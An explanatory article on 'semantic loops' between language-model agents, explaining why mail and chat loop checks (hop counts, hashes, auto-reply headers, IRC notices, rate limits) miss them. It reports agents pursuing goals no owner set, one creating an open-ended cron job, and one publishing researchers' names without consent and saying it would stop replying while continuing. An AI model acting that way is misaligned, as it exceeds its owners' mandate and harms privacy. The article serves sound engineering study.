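# Semantic loops between language-model agents, and why classic loop detection misses them

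## What a semantic loop is

A semantic loop is an exchange between two or more language-model agents in which each message triggers the next, no owner's task moves forward, and the text does not repeat exactly. For example, two customer-service agents might keep thanking each other in different words, or two agents might finish a job and then keep doing work that nobody requested. Each message can read like ordinary business correspondence on its own.

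Earlier mail systems and bots could also get stuck replying to each other endlessly. Engineers learned to stop these loops by counting relays, comparing copies or reading a label on the message, but a semantic loop can pass all three checks.

### Agents, owners and the history behind each reply

A language model takes in text and returns text. An agent is a language model connected to memory, tools or message channels so that it can act for someone over many steps. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) uses the word similarly. Its agents ran around the clock on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that links a model to chat, email, files and a scheduler. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes an agent's usual cycle: it reasons, calls a tool, reads the result, updates its state and starts again, until it completes the task or reaches a bound. A bound is a fixed limit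 on turns, time, money or tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

An agent's owner is the person or organisation that runs it, pays for it and can stop it. Two agents that correspond by email often have different owners, each of whom controls only one of them.

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a turn as a single contribution from one speaker to a dialogue. Here, each message is one turn.

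The model keeps nothing from one turn to the next. OpenAI's developer guide *Conversation state* calls each text request "independent and stateless", so earlier messages must be sent again with the new one if the model is to take account of them. Anthropic's *Working with messages* gives the same rule and adds that a developer can write the model's earlier replies, and the model will continue from them. An agent's memory of a conversation is therefore whatever its software includes in the model's input, which is usually more than the messages. In the simulations of *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026), each agent's next utterance depended on a standing instruction, an assigned identity, a buffer of recent dialogue and a long-term memory of past interactions.

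OpenAI's software can store the history for the developer, but OpenAI still bills for all the earlier input tokens in the chain. Suppose two agents exchange a total of 100 messages of 100 tokens each, and neither trims the history. They write 10,000 tokens, but the model has to read all the earlier messages to produce each new one, so it reads 100 × (0 + 1 + … + 99) = 495,000 tokens over the whole exchange. Doubling the number of messages roughly quadruples that figure.

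One can write such an exchange as two functions that feed each other. Let A stand for everything on one side (model, instructions, files, memory) and B for everything on the other. Let aₙ be A's nth message and bₙ be B's. If A writes first, then

aₙ₊₁ = A(a₁, b₁, …, aₙ, bₙ)

bₙ₊₁ = B(a₁, b₁, …, aₙ, bₙ, aₙ₊₁)

A's next message depends on the history, which ends with B's last message. B's next message depends on the same history with A's new message added. In the simplest case, each side reads only the latest message, and the exchange reduces to aₙ₊₁ = A(B(aₙ)). This is an instance of a(t+1) = F(a(t)), the form that Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, uses for any process whose output becomes its next input. Models normally choose their words with some randomness, so the same history can lead to different replies. The two equations include no stopping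 condition, so the exchange ends only if A or B returns no message or something outside them intervenes.

### The delivery-date example

The following emails are invented, and later sections refer to them by number. A buyer's purchasing agent has to set a delivery date for 400 valves, and a supplier's sales agent has to book the delivery.

| No. | Sender | Email | Change to either owner's task |
|---|---|---|---|
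| 1 | Buyer's agent | Can you deliver the 400 valves on 12 January? | Request made |
| 2 | Supplier's agent | The earliest we can do is 14 January. Shall I book it? | New date offered |
| 3 | Buyer's agent | Yes, please book 14 January. | Date agreed |
| 4 | Supplier's agent | Booked. The 400 valves will arrive on 14 January. | Delivery booked; both tasks complete |
| 5 | Buyer's agent | Thank you, we have the shipment down for the 14th. | None |
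| 6 | Supplier's agent | Great, so everyone is set for that Thursday. | None |
| 7 | Buyer's agent | Perfect, mid-January it is. Should we draw up a shared checklist for future deliveries? | None |
| 8 | Supplier's agent | Good idea. I have drafted twelve steps. Could you review the first six? | None |

Message 8 ends with a question, so a ninth message is likely.

### Two senses of "loop"

People who work with language models use "loop" for two different things. One is repeated content, where a model keeps producing the same output. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studies a clear case, in which a very small model repeats an identical tool call after getting feedback that it failed. In the standard setup, 29% of runs ended this way. Comparing strings works for this kind of loop because the repeats are exact. Setups that banned the failed string reduced the share to between 4% and 12%, and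 there was no sign of the model rewording a call to get around the ban.

The other thing is a trigger loop, in which each message causes the next, regardless of content. The test is whether a message would still have been sent without the one before it. Without message 5, the supplier's agent would have had nothing to answer and would not have sent message 6.

Repetition and self-triggering can each occur without the other. OpenClaw by default prompts its agents every 30 minutes to go through a checklist. The content repeats, but a clock triggers each prompt, not the previous prompt. An exchange can also keep triggering itself without repeating, as an experiment by Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025) shows. *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* describes 50 conversations of 50 messages each between Mistral Nemo and Llama 2, in which each model read only the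 other's latest text. In 35 of them, the models fell into repeating the same or similar sentences. The other 15 ended without a repetitive loop, and some of these moved far from their opening subject, in places jumping to code or lists of numbers. The models were connected the same way in all 50. They were older models without instruction training, each reply was capped at 50 tokens, and a script requested every message, so these counts don't show how often deployed agents do either.

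The causal pattern can also be hard to see from the text. Shapira and colleagues report that one owner became alarmed that two agents seemed to be answering each other endlessly, and took one of them down. It turned out that a person had been prompting them every few messages to write more.

A trigger loop is not a fault in itself, since any conversation in which people answer each other has the same shape. In the example, messages 1 to 4 form a chain of triggers, and they get the valves delivered. *When Agents Do Not Stop* argues that what matters is whether an effective bound covers the path by which outputs come back as inputs. A semantic loop is a trigger loop that advances no owner's task and does not repeat its text exactly. The one in the example begins at message 5.

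### Cycling, escalating, drifting

Messages 5 and 6 start a paraphrase loop, a semantic loop that returns to the same meaning in different words. It is easy to overlook because people also have good reasons to restate what they hear. Jurafsky and Martin describe how speakers show that they have understood each other, which linguists call grounding. Restating the other person's point in new words is one of the stronger methods. In their sample phone call, a travel agent answers a client's choice of flight with "On the 11th? OK.", reads back the details and moves on to the return journey. They also note that a short acknowledgement such as "uh-huh" needs no acknowledgement in return. This convention can fail between two agents on email, because the acknowledgement arrives as another message and may trigger another reply.

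Escalation is growth from turn to turn in intensity, commitments or resources used. Message 7 contains a proposal for a checklist, and message 8 contains twelve steps and a request for a review. If message 9 contained an offer of a weekly call and message 10 an offer of a shared database, the escalation would be clear. Escalation can also happen without a change of subject. For example, two agents disputing a late-delivery penalty could make increasingly severe threats.

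Drift occurs when an exchange moves away from its starting subject or task and does not return. If the agents had gone from the delivery date to the weather in January and stayed there, that would be little more than drift. Goal shift is the more consequential kind, in which the agents begin to pursue an aim that no owner gave them. The checklist is such an aim. In a similar real case, two of the agents run by Shapira and colleagues ended up designing a coordination protocol during an exchange that lasted at least nine days.

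The forms mix, as they do here within four messages. All of them lack progress, meaning a checkable change that brings an owner's task nearer to completion. The length of an exchange is a poor guide to whether it is making progress. If two agents negotiate a contract of forty clauses over 200 emails and settle another clause every few emails, the exchange is long and expensive but productive, and stopping it at message 50 would do harm. George, Ray and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction between productive and bad cycles in *Unsupervised Cycle Detection in Agentic Applications*.

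The text of an exchange may not be enough to tell whether it is making progress, because that depends on what the owners asked for. If the buyer's firm requires a written acknowledgement of every booking, message 5 completes part of a task and the loop starts one message later. If the supplier sees the checklist and tells the agent to finish it, work on the checklist counts as progress from then on. Neither the firm's requirement nor the supplier's instruction would appear in the emails.

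### Measuring closeness in meaning

To tell a paraphrase loop from drift, software needs to compare meanings. Comparing words is not enough. A common measure of word overlap, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of distinct words two texts share by the number of distinct words across both. Messages 5 and 6 share only the word "for" out of 16 distinct words, so their similarity is 1/16, or about 0.06, and by this measure they are almost unrelated.

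The usual alternative is an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text so that texts of similar meaning lie close together. A separate model, trained for the purpose, produces the list. The two embedding models in OpenAI's *Vector embeddings* return 1,536 and 3,072 numbers by default. One can think of each list as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions, and cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows point the same way:

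cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The top of the fraction is the dot product, which is found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The bottom is the product of the arrows' lengths, where a length is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result is 1 for arrows in the same direction, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for arrows in opposite directions. Cosine distance is 1 minus this value. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives an example in which each word has three numbers, counting how often it occurs near "pie", "data" and "computer". The cosine is 0.996 for "information" and "digital", and 0.018 for "information" and "cherry".

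The same can be done by hand for the emails. Give each message three invented scores, for how much it concerns the delivery date, acknowledgement and the checklist:

- message 5: (4, 3, 0)
- message 6: (3, 4, 0)
- message 8: (0, 3, 4)

Each arrow has length 5, since 16 + 9 = 25. For messages 5 and 6 the dot product is 4×3 + 3×4 + 0×0 = 24, and the cosine similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. For messages 5 and 8 it is 4×0 + 3×3 + 0×4 = 9, and the similarity is 9/25 = 0.36. So the re-confirmation that looked unrelated word by word comes out as nearly the same message, and the checklist as something else. (In real embeddings the individual numbers have no such readable meaning.)

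Two messages can be highly similar even when the second makes progress. An email moving the delivery to the 21st would also score about (4, 3, 0), because none of the three numbers depends on the date. A real embedding has more numbers with which to represent the change, but it still measures what a message is about rather than its effect on an order. Tacheny also points out that many embedding models produce arrows that lie within a narrow cone, so even unrelated texts get high similarity scores. He adjusts the raw scores to match human ratings.

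The choice of which messages to compare also matters. If every message points 10 degrees away from the one before, always turning in the same direction, neighbouring messages have a similarity of about 0.985, so the exchange seems barely to change. After nine such steps, however, it is at right angles to its first message, and the similarity to the start is 0. Tacheny therefore tracks similarity to both the previous text and the first. He fed one small model its own output for 50 steps on each of two tasks, starting from the same sentence about music. When the model had to rewrite the sentence more fluently while keeping its meaning, similarity to the previous step stayed between 0.82 and 0.95, and similarity to the start settled near 0.75. When it had to summarise the sentence and then negate it, similarity to the previous step swung mostly between 0.2 and 0.6, and similarity to the start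 stayed mostly below 0.2. With one reported run per task and only a single model in each, these results illustrate the measures but provide little evidence about pairs of agents.

Escalation doesn't fit this description well. An email threatening a €1,000 penalty and one threatening a €100,000 penalty are about the same thing and may lie close together, so a program looking for growth would have to track the amounts, the promises or the tokens used.

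## Hop counts, duplicate suppression and auto-reply headers: what each checks and what passes it

The emails in the delivery-date example pass through ordinary mail servers, which have had loop checks for decades. Two servers with conflicting settings can pass one message back and forth, and two out-of-office programs can keep replying to each other. Mail software checks for these two cases separately, and chat networks have their own rules. Applying each check to the eight emails shows where, if anywhere, it would end the exchange.

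### Hop counts

An email has a body and a header, a block of lines such as From, To and Subject that software reads. Each server that handles the email adds a line beginning "Received:". When two servers keep passing the same email to each other, these lines pile up, and a server with a limit refuses the email once their number gets too high. Klensin (2008), in *SMTP*, the mail standard also known as RFC 5321, calls this method effective, "although rarely optimal", and recommends a limit of at least 100 lines. (RFCs, short for Requests for Comments, are the documents in which internet standards appear.)

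The limit has to be generous because some mail legitimately takes a long route. *Tools in the war on mail loops* (Bernstein, 1997), which describes the mail server qmail, mentions messages that took 20 hops. The mail server sendmail stops at 25 by default, and O'Reilly's *Sendmail, 3rd Edition* recommends 50 or more. *Re: Loop control* (2001), a post to an email standards mailing list, quotes a tighter proposal from Dave Crocker to count only the lines that name one's own server and refuse the message after three or four. The poster needed a limit of 12 because a single trip through the local system added several such lines.

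A hop count works only if a looping email is one message whose header keeps growing. Cisco warns that deleting the Received lines is a common cause of runaway loops. An agent's reply also resets the count, because it is a new message with a new header. If each email in the example passes through four servers, messages 1 and 8 both arrive with four Received lines, and message 1,000 would too. A reply normally identifies the email it answers in its In-Reply-To header, but a hop count ignores that line.

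Mail administrators already knew of this gap. Axway's *Detecting routing and message loops using EMF* distinguishes routing loops from message loops. In a routing loop, one message circulates until the product stops it at 100 Received lines. In a message loop, an administrator has to work out what the messages have in common and write a rule against them. In *Detect mail loops in mimedefang ?*, Suter (2005) answers someone who had noticed that a bounced message gets new Received lines. Suter concedes that a loop could in theory go undetected, but considers sendmail's hop limit enough in practice. That judgement was reasonable for mail servers in 2005, but it doesn't apply to two agents that write a new email every time.

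Bernstein explains most clearly why hop counting normally works. He ranks all mail in one list. Ordinary messages come first, ordered by hop count, then bounces (notices that a message could not be delivered), then notices about failed bounces. Every program in qmail that sends mail automatically must produce something further down the list than the message it received. A hop limit makes the list finite, so every chain of messages must end. As he notes, this means no such program ever answers an ordinary message with an entirely new ordinary message. An agent does this with every reply, which puts the exchange back at the top of the list.

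Bernstein calls hop counting "a weapon of last resort" even where it works, because a loop can do great damage before it reaches the limit. In his example, a user has three accounts and sets each to forward its mail to the other two. Every message becomes two at each hop, so with a limit of 50 the original sender receives 2⁵⁰ bounces, more than a quadrillion.

### Duplicate suppression

An email normally has a Message-ID, an identifier that no other email shares. A server can store the IDs of the mail it handles and refuse any it has handled before. Crocker objected in *Re: Loop control* that a message may have good reason to pass through the same site twice. A more precise method records the addresses a message has reached. Each qmail program that forwards or answers delivered mail adds a Delivered-To line with its own address, and refuses the message if that exact line is already there.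 Crocker's draft specification of the Delivered-To field gives the example of two mailing lists that are members of each other. Without such a check, a message to either list would circulate forever.

Comparing IDs finds copies of the same message. Message 6 is a new message, so it would have its own ID even if the supplier's agent had sent back the same words as message 5.

Software can compare the text instead, usually by using a hash, a short string calculated from a text of any length. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing one character almost always gives a completely different one. A program can therefore keep the hashes of old messages and look for a match. This catches two programs that keep sending each other an identical notice. It does not catch messages 5 and 6, which have one word in common. It would even miss the buyer's agent resending message 5 with "Thanks"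 in place of "Thank you", because the hash would be new.

An exact match can also be harmless. An agent negotiating a forty-clause contract might write "Agreed, next clause please" forty times and settle a clause each time.

Some agent frameworks still rely on hashes. *Source code for calute.runtime.loop_detection* (Zare Chavoshi, 2025) stores the name of each tool an agent calls and a hash of the arguments it passes. The third identical call in a row produces a warning, and the fifth produces a signal to block the call. This would suit the very small model in *Feedback That Backfires*, which repeated its failed calls exactly. But when an agent sends email through a tool, the text of the email is one of the arguments, so each new wording produces a new hash and the count restarts at one.

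The same code also checks for an agent switching back and forth between two tools, ignoring the arguments. It warns at four switches in a row and signals a block at six. Suppose the buyer's agent sends emails with one tool and reads them with another. It sends message 1, reads message 2, sends message 3 and so on. Sending message 5 is the fourth switch and sending message 7 is the sixth, so the check would catch the proposal for a checklist. It would also catch a message 7 that settled the last point of a contract. It would miss the loop if the agent looked at a calendar between reading and sending, because the last four calls would then involve three tools.

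Zare Chavoshi advises developers to create a new detector for each turn or session. If an agent starts a new turn for each incoming email, a per-turn detector never collects enough history for either check to find anything. The code also caps calls at 25 per turn, which has the same weakness in this setup.

### Exact repeats on Wikipedia

Exact comparison works well on real loops between programs on Wikipedia, where volunteers run bots that edit articles from their own accounts. When one bot undoes another's edit, the page returns to exactly the same text as before, so its hash matches the earlier one. *Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2016) used such matches to find reverts in 13 language editions over roughly Wikipedia's first ten years. On the English edition, a bot reverted other bots 105 times on average, while a human editor reverted other humans 3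 times. Some pairs of bots kept reverting each other for years, typically with about a month between reverts. *Computational Sociology of Humans and Machines; Conflict and Collaboration* (2024) repeats the finding and adds that human editors had not detected these pairs.

The averages make the problem look worse than it is, because bots edit far more than people do. In Tsvetkova and colleagues' English data, reverts between bots made up 0.2% of edits, compared with 7.9% for reverts between humans.

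Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, then asked how many of the reverts were fights. They collected 561,936 reverts between bots on articles in seven languages, up to the end of 2016, again by comparing hashes. On the English edition, the reverted bot did not revert back in 93.2% of cases, and the median revert came 138 days after the original edit. Most of the work was routine maintenance. In one case that news reports had presented as a fight, an editor renamed the article on relations between Japan and the United States, and a bot updated a page that forwards readers to it. Seven months later another editor restored the old title, and a different bot updated the forwarding page again. The second update counted as a revert because it returned the page to its earlier text, although both bots had worked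 correctly.

Geiger and Halfaker sorted the reverts by the notes that bots leave with their edits and checked samples by hand. They estimated that about 0.5% of the reverts were real conflict, and no more than 4% on their most cautious estimate. The two studies cover different years and languages, but Geiger and Halfaker's figures are the better guide because only their later study checked what the bots were doing when they restored a text.

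Two pairs of bots did get into real loops, each with 41 back-and-forth reverts on a single page. Mathbot wrote links in a long form in its daily updates, and FrescoBot shortened them every month or two from April 2010 until October 2012. In July 2016, a bug made CyberBot II delete part of a reference it should have repaired. AnomieBOT put the reference back, CyberBot II deleted it again, and the two made 41 reverts in four days. They made 396 reverts in all, across 15 pages, while CyberBot II attached a note to its edits claiming to have rescued a source.

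Researchers could find these loops because each bot restored an earlier version of the text exactly. If two language-model agents disagreed about a paragraph and each rewrote it in new words, the page's hash might never match an earlier one, in which case neither study's method would count any reverts.

### Labels and empty return addresses

Two automatic responders can also loop without the same message coming back, since each reply is new. *Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail* (Moore, 2004), the standard known as RFC 3834, addresses this case mainly with a header line called Auto-Submitted. A program should label an automatic answer "auto-replied" and label automatic mail that answers nothing, such as a nightly report, "auto-generated". Other automatic responders should not answer an email with either label.

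A second barrier uses the return address on an email's "envelope", the delivery information that servers pass to each other. This address is separate from the From line that people read, and failure notices go to it. A responder may leave it empty, and Moore forbids other responders to send anything to an empty address. Klensin likewise says that automatic mail programs should not reply to messages with an empty return address.

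The third barrier is a record of earlier replies. A vacation responder should not send the same response to the same person more than once within several days, and Moore recommends seven days as the default.

Moore shows how the rules combine in a vacation program, which tells senders that someone is away. Suppose an employee at the buyer's firm turns the program on, sends one last email to a contact at the supplier, and leaves. The contact is away too, so the supplier's copy of the program sends a notice. The notice has the label "auto-replied" and an empty return address, either of which stops the buyer's program from answering. If a faulty server removes the label and fills in the address, the buyer's program sends a notice back, but the supplier's program has already answered this sender in the past seven days, so it sends nothing and the exchange ends. The program also ignores mailing-list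 mail, apparent spam, and emails that don't name its user as a recipient.

These rules cover an agent that answers someone's email. Moore calls a program a "Personal Responder" if it receives mail for one address, tries to classify its content and responds accordingly. The agent's replies should therefore have the label, but they might not, for several reasons.

The label is only recommended, and the sending software has to add it. Moore recommends leaving it off mail that a person submits. An agent with access to a person's mailbox may use the same email program as that person, and in that case its mail looks like theirs unless the agent's developer adds the label. A reply that an agent drafts and a person approves with one click is a borderline case. An earlier draft, *The auto-submitted e-mail header fields* (Palme, 1997), uses explicit human control as the test, which suggests that an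 approved reply needs no label, even if the person didn't read it.

Even conventional automatic mail often lacks a label marking it as automatic. Tournoij (2015) wrote a detector for such mail and ran it on about 100,000 emails. Some systems used none of the well-defined labels, so he added indirect clues: a sender address containing "noreply", no plain-text version, or traces of a programming library in the header. These clues work for newsletters and order confirmations, but an agent that writes from a person's own account may leave none of them.

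If every agent labelled its mail, the labels would stop the loop in the delivery-date example, but they would also keep the agents from arranging the delivery. The buyer's agent would mark message 1 "auto-generated", and a supplier's agent that followed the rule would not answer it. If a person at the buyer's firm had written message 1, the supplier's agent could answer, but its offer of 14 January would be marked "auto-replied", and under the same rule the buyer's agent could not reply.

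Moore foresees responders that want an answer from another responder. They may give that responder's address for replies, but they "MUST prevent mail loops", and he doesn't specify how. Owners who want their agents to correspond would have to make an exception to the rule about labels and then need another protection against loops.

A drawback of leaving the return address empty is that the sender no longer receives failure notices. If message 4 never arrived, the supplier's agent could not learn this from the mail system. Klensin also says that a message should have a valid return address unless a standard requires an empty one, and no standard requires an empty one for a booking confirmation.

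### Palme's counter for automatic replies

Besides "auto-generated" and "auto-replied", Palme's draft had a third value, "inter-application", for automatic processes that are meant to email each other. One of his examples is a weather station that emails its readings to a database. The value came with a number that starts at 0 and goes up by 1 with each automatic response to an automatic message. In the 1997 version, the recipient decides when the number is too high. An earlier version counted down and left it to the sender to stop.

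In the delivery-date example, message 1 would have the number 0, message 2 the number 1, and message 8 the number 7. This number measures how long two programs have been answering each other, which is much more relevant to a trigger loop than the distance one message has travelled, as measured by a hop count. Changes in wording don't affect the number.

The number is accurate only if both sides pass it on. If the buyer's agent left it out each time, the supplier's agent would have to assume 0 and could never count past 1. The number also doesn't measure progress, so the 200-email negotiation would reach 199. Palme sets no maximum and warns that the counter should not replace other loop controls.

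The draft never became a standard. According to Moore, it got through the final call for comments without significant objections, then stalled over minor ones. In 2004 he took the Auto-Submitted field from the draft and simplified it, leaving out "inter-application" and the number. The new version allows additional keywords and parameters, so someone could add a counter, but the organisations at both ends would have to support it.

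### Rules in chat

Internet Relay Chat (IRC), an early text-chat system, based its loop protection on the type of message. Its 1993 specification, RFC 1459 (Oikarinen and Reed), provides for ordinary messages and notices. *NewsServ* (Church, 2003) quotes the specification's rule that no program may ever reply automatically to a notice. According to the specification, notices are typically for "automatons", which it describes as "clients with either an AI or other interactive program controlling their actions".

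A bot that follows the rule answers every ordinary message with a notice. If the recipient is another bot, it must not respond to the notice, so the exchange ends after one question and one answer. According to the help text for *notice* in irssi, a widely used chat program, bots and scripts usually reply this way. Another chat program, EPIC, enforces the rule. It turns a script's answer to an ordinary message into a notice, and if a script tries to answer a notice, it shows an error and sends nothing.

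This works well for a bot that looks up the weather. A negotiation takes more than one question and one answer, so agents would have to use ordinary messages. The rule doesn't limit automatic replies to ordinary messages, and Moore's email rules don't cover them either, because he expressly excludes instant messaging.

A chat bot can also ignore every message from an account marked as a bot. This relies on every bot being marked, and Wikipedia's experience suggests that some may not be. Bots there need approval and normally have their own accounts, but Geiger and Halfaker found that many of these accounts lacked the official bot marker, because administrators had removed it from inactive bots or never given it to some approved ones. They had to combine several lists to identify 6,522 current and former bot accounts. An agent that uses its owner's chat account has no mark, and if it did, bots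 that obeyed the mark would also ignore its useful messages.

### Limits that ignore content

Under the rule of one notice per sender in seven days, a program that has already answered an address sends it nothing more that week, whatever the new email contains, so a semantic loop cannot get past the rule by changing its wording. Moore's general recommendation is slightly weaker. It only covers sending "the same response" again, so an agent that rewrites its reply each time could arguably comply. The vacation program in his example follows the stricter rule.

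The strict version stops the two agents' exchange too early. Message 1 isn't a reply, so message 2 is the first reply of the week from the supplier's agent, and message 3 is the first from the buyer's agent. Message 4 would be the second reply from the supplier's agent to the same address, so it is blocked and the buyer never gets confirmation of the booking.

The table shows where each safeguard would stop the example if both sides followed it. The limit of 10 for Palme's counter is invented.

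| Safeguard | Last email sent | Booking confirmed? | Needless emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hop limit of 100 | No stop | Yes | No limit |
| Comparison of message IDs or text hashes | No stop | Yes | No limit |
| No reply to mail labelled as automatic | 1 | No | 0 |
| Replies only as notices, as on IRC | 2 | No | 0 |
| One reply per sender in 7 days | 3 | No | 0 |
| qmail's Delivered-To lines, copied into each reply | 3 | No | 0 |
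| Palme's counter, no reply to number 10 or higher | 11 | Yes | 7 |

Unlike an ordinary email program, a qmail program that answers mail copies the old Received and Delivered-To lines into its reply. Message 3 would therefore reach the supplier's agent with that agent's own Delivered-To line already in the header, and the agent would have to refuse it. The hop count would also continue from one reply to the next, because the Received lines are copied.

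A shorter waiting period does less harm to useful conversations. Tournoij allows one automatic reply per address every five minutes, as a last precaution against mail programs that his other checks miss. If two programs answer each other within seconds, the limit blocks the second reply and ends the loop. But agents can be much slower. If two agents read their mail only when a scheduler prompts them every half hour, OpenClaw's default, each could send 48 replies a day without reaching the limit.

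A limit on the total number of replies catches slow loops as well as fast ones, but someone has to choose the limit. Ten replies are more than enough to settle a delivery date, but that limit would end the forty-clause negotiation at its eleventh email. A limit of 250 would let the negotiation finish, but it would also let the two agents in the example send 247 needless emails.

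## Why an agent keeps replying

Most agent software calls the model whenever a message arrives and sends whatever the model writes, so an agent is unlikely to end an exchange by staying silent.

### The reply rule

*MARG* (2024) describes a strict version of this rule. In MARG, a leader agent and several worker agents review a scientific paper together. When a worker receives a message, the software adds it to the worker's history, runs the model and always treats the output as a reply to the leader, so the worker cannot read a message without replying.

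The model is unlikely to stay silent on its own. It writes tokens until it produces one that marks the end of the reply. It could produce that token first and return an empty reply, but chat models learn mostly from examples in which a message gets a written answer. A developer who wants an agent to be able to stay silent therefore has to give it an explicit way to do so.

OpenClaw has such an option for its half-hourly prompts, called heartbeats. If nothing on the checklist needs attention, the agent answers HEARTBEAT_OK, and the software discards the answer. The model still produces text, but nobody receives it, so it can't trigger anything.

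Another approach is to make sending a separate step. MARG's leader has to write "SEND MESSAGE:" in front of a message to send it. If the marker is missing, the leader may have nothing to send, or it may have forgotten the format, which it sometimes did, especially in long conversations. HEARTBEAT_OK avoids this ambiguity because the agent has to state that it has nothing to report.

Instructions can push an agent to reply even when it has the option to stay silent. In *Evaluating Generative Models as Interactive Emergent Representations of Human-Like Collaborative Behavior* (2026), agents in a shared game speak only by calling a tool, so they can stay silent by not calling it. But according to the tool's description, when an agent hears what others are saying or doing, "it is important to acknowledge it". If two agents followed this literally, every acknowledgement would require another.

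Even an unreliable option to stay silent can greatly shorten a loop, since one silence ends the exchange if nothing else prompts the agents to continue. If an agent receiving a needless message stays silent with probability q, the expected number of further messages is (1 − q)/q, which is 9 if q is 10% and 99 if q is 1%. If q is 0, the exchange never ends. The formula assumes that q stays constant, which may be too optimistic because the model rereads the history each time, and forty polite replies may make another one more likely.

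### The closing problem

People also have to work to end a conversation. In *Opening Up Closings*, an early work of conversation analysis (the close study of recorded talk), Schegloff and Sacks (1973) studied how they do it. The end of one speaker's turn is normally the other's cue to speak, so a conversation doesn't end on its own. The speakers have to reach a point together where the end of a turn no longer calls for a reply, and where the silence that follows doesn't seem like a failure to answer.

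People end a conversation with paired utterances, in which the first calls for the second, as a question calls for an answer. One speaker's goodbye calls for a goodbye from the other, which completes the pair and needs no reply. Before the goodbyes, one speaker usually says something like "OK" or "well", which adds nothing and gives the other a chance to raise anything they haven't mentioned. If the other speaker also just says "OK", both can say goodbye and hang up.

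In the delivery-date example, message 4 answers the request in message 3 and leaves nothing open. In message 5, the buyer's agent thanks the supplier's agent, which invites a "you're welcome", and restates the date, which invites a confirmation. Message 6 confirms the date and adds nothing, much like an "OK". On the phone, the buyer could now say "OK, bye". The buyer's agent starts message 7 that way, with "Perfect, mid-January it is", but then raises something new by asking whether to draw up a checklist. People use this point in a conversation to bring up things they had forgotten. A model that has to write something there can always come up with a proposal, and a proposal phrased as a question needs an answer.

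A perfect closing would not have ended the exchange either, because the reply rule treats every message as one that calls for a reply, and email has no equivalent of hanging up. If messages 7 and 8 had both been "Goodbye", message 8 would still have arrived as a new message, and the software would have called the buyer's model again.

The timing of an agent's silence also matters. If the buyer's agent had sent nothing after message 4, the supplier's agent would have had no reason to write again. If the supplier's agent had sent nothing after message 7, it would have left a question unanswered, and the buyer's agent might have sent a reminder.

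### Endless thanks and goodbyes

Loops of this kind appeared early in research on language-model agents. *CAMEL* (Li, Hammoud and colleagues, 2023) paired two agents, both running on gpt-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model. One agent played a user giving instructions and the other an assistant carrying them out. In one pair, a stock trader instructed a Python programmer to build a trading bot. Some pairs ended up repeatedly thanking each other or saying goodbye without advancing the task. Sometimes the agents recognised that they were in a loop but still didn't get out of it.

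Li and colleagues instructed the assistant to end every solution with "Next request" to keep the conversation going. To end it, they gave the user agent a fixed word to send once the task was done, and the software closed the chat when that word appeared. This solves the closing problem because the chat ends before the other agent can answer. The software also ended a chat if the user agent gave no instruction for three rounds, which would catch most exchanges of thanks, and it capped every chat at 40 messages to limit the cost.

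Li and colleagues generated 25,000 conversations for their main dataset and gave examples of the loops. The examples show that the loops happened, but not how common they were.

*MARG* reports almost the same thing. The leader thanked the workers for their feedback, they told it that it was welcome, it thanked them for their responses, and so on, often after the task was complete. The workers couldn't avoid replying, because the software sent whatever they wrote. The leader could have ended the exchange at any point by leaving out "SEND MESSAGE:", but the model kept generating it.

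No one seems to have published a rerun of CAMEL with later models, so it is unknown whether current models would still do this in the same setup. The closest evidence comes from two conversations that Shapira and colleagues set up in 2026 between Ash and Flux, two agents running on the model Kimi K2.5. In the first, a researcher asked Ash to compare notes with Flux on their recent projects. Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself and started posting its source code to compare. After about six minutes, it cleared up the confusion and ended the conversation without help. In the second, the exchange that lasted at least nine days, the agents had instructions to answer each other with a follow-up question every time. A later model therefore ended a conversation at least once when its instructions allowed it, but two conversations are too few to show how reliably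 it does so.

### "I'm done responding"

An agent can also announce that it will stop replying and then continue. Ash had published the names of six researchers without their consent, and one of them confronted it in a public chat channel. The researcher rejected each remedy Ash offered and demanded more, until Ash agreed to leave the server. Ash announced over a dozen times that it was done responding, but it answered whenever someone new addressed it.

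Shapira and colleagues attribute Ash's continued replies to the software. Ash could not filter incoming messages or halt its own processing, and they conclude that "even a perfectly calibrated agent would fail here without a mute function". They attribute its growing concessions to the model's training, which favours being helpful and responding to people in distress. Both explanations are plausible, but Shapira and colleagues didn't test either by adding a mute function or changing the model.

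This was not a semantic loop, since Ash was replying to people, who could decide whether to write again. But the same weakness would matter between two agents, because "I'm done responding" is a message, and under the reply rule the other agent would answer it with something like "Understood, thank you for letting me know."

A mute function does more than a silence option because it stops the software from calling the model when the muted agent sends a message. With a silence option, the software still calls the model for each new message, and the model has to choose silence every time. But an agent that mutes another also misses messages it needs. If the buyer's agent muted the supplier's agent after message 4, it would never learn that the delivery had slipped to the 21st.

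### Heartbeats and scheduled restarts

An exchange can restart after both agents have gone silent. An OpenClaw agent can edit the checklist that its heartbeats refer to, and the tasks on it may include replying to email. If the buyer's agent had added "follow up on the shared checklist", the next heartbeat could have restarted the exchange up to half an hour after it stopped. OpenClaw can also run scheduled tasks, called cron jobs, and post the results to a chat channel. During the nine-day exchange, Flux created a cron job with no end date that kept checking for new messages from Ash.

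Even a small chance that a heartbeat prompts a needless email to the other agent adds up quickly. Suppose the chance is 1%. Two agents receive 96 heartbeats a day between them, so they would restart the exchange about once a day. If each email then had a 10% chance of going unanswered, every restart would lead to nine further emails on average, making about ten needless emails a day in total.

A restart also breaks the chain of triggers, because the clock, rather than an earlier message, triggers the first new email. A program that traces which message triggered which would therefore record several short exchanges instead of one long one.

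In Shapira and colleagues' study, the heartbeats and cron jobs that could restart an agent often failed to run because of bugs. Even after an update fixed some of these bugs, the agents did not use either mechanism to pursue a goal without explicit instructions, and they tended to ask their owners what to do next.

### Software causes and model causes

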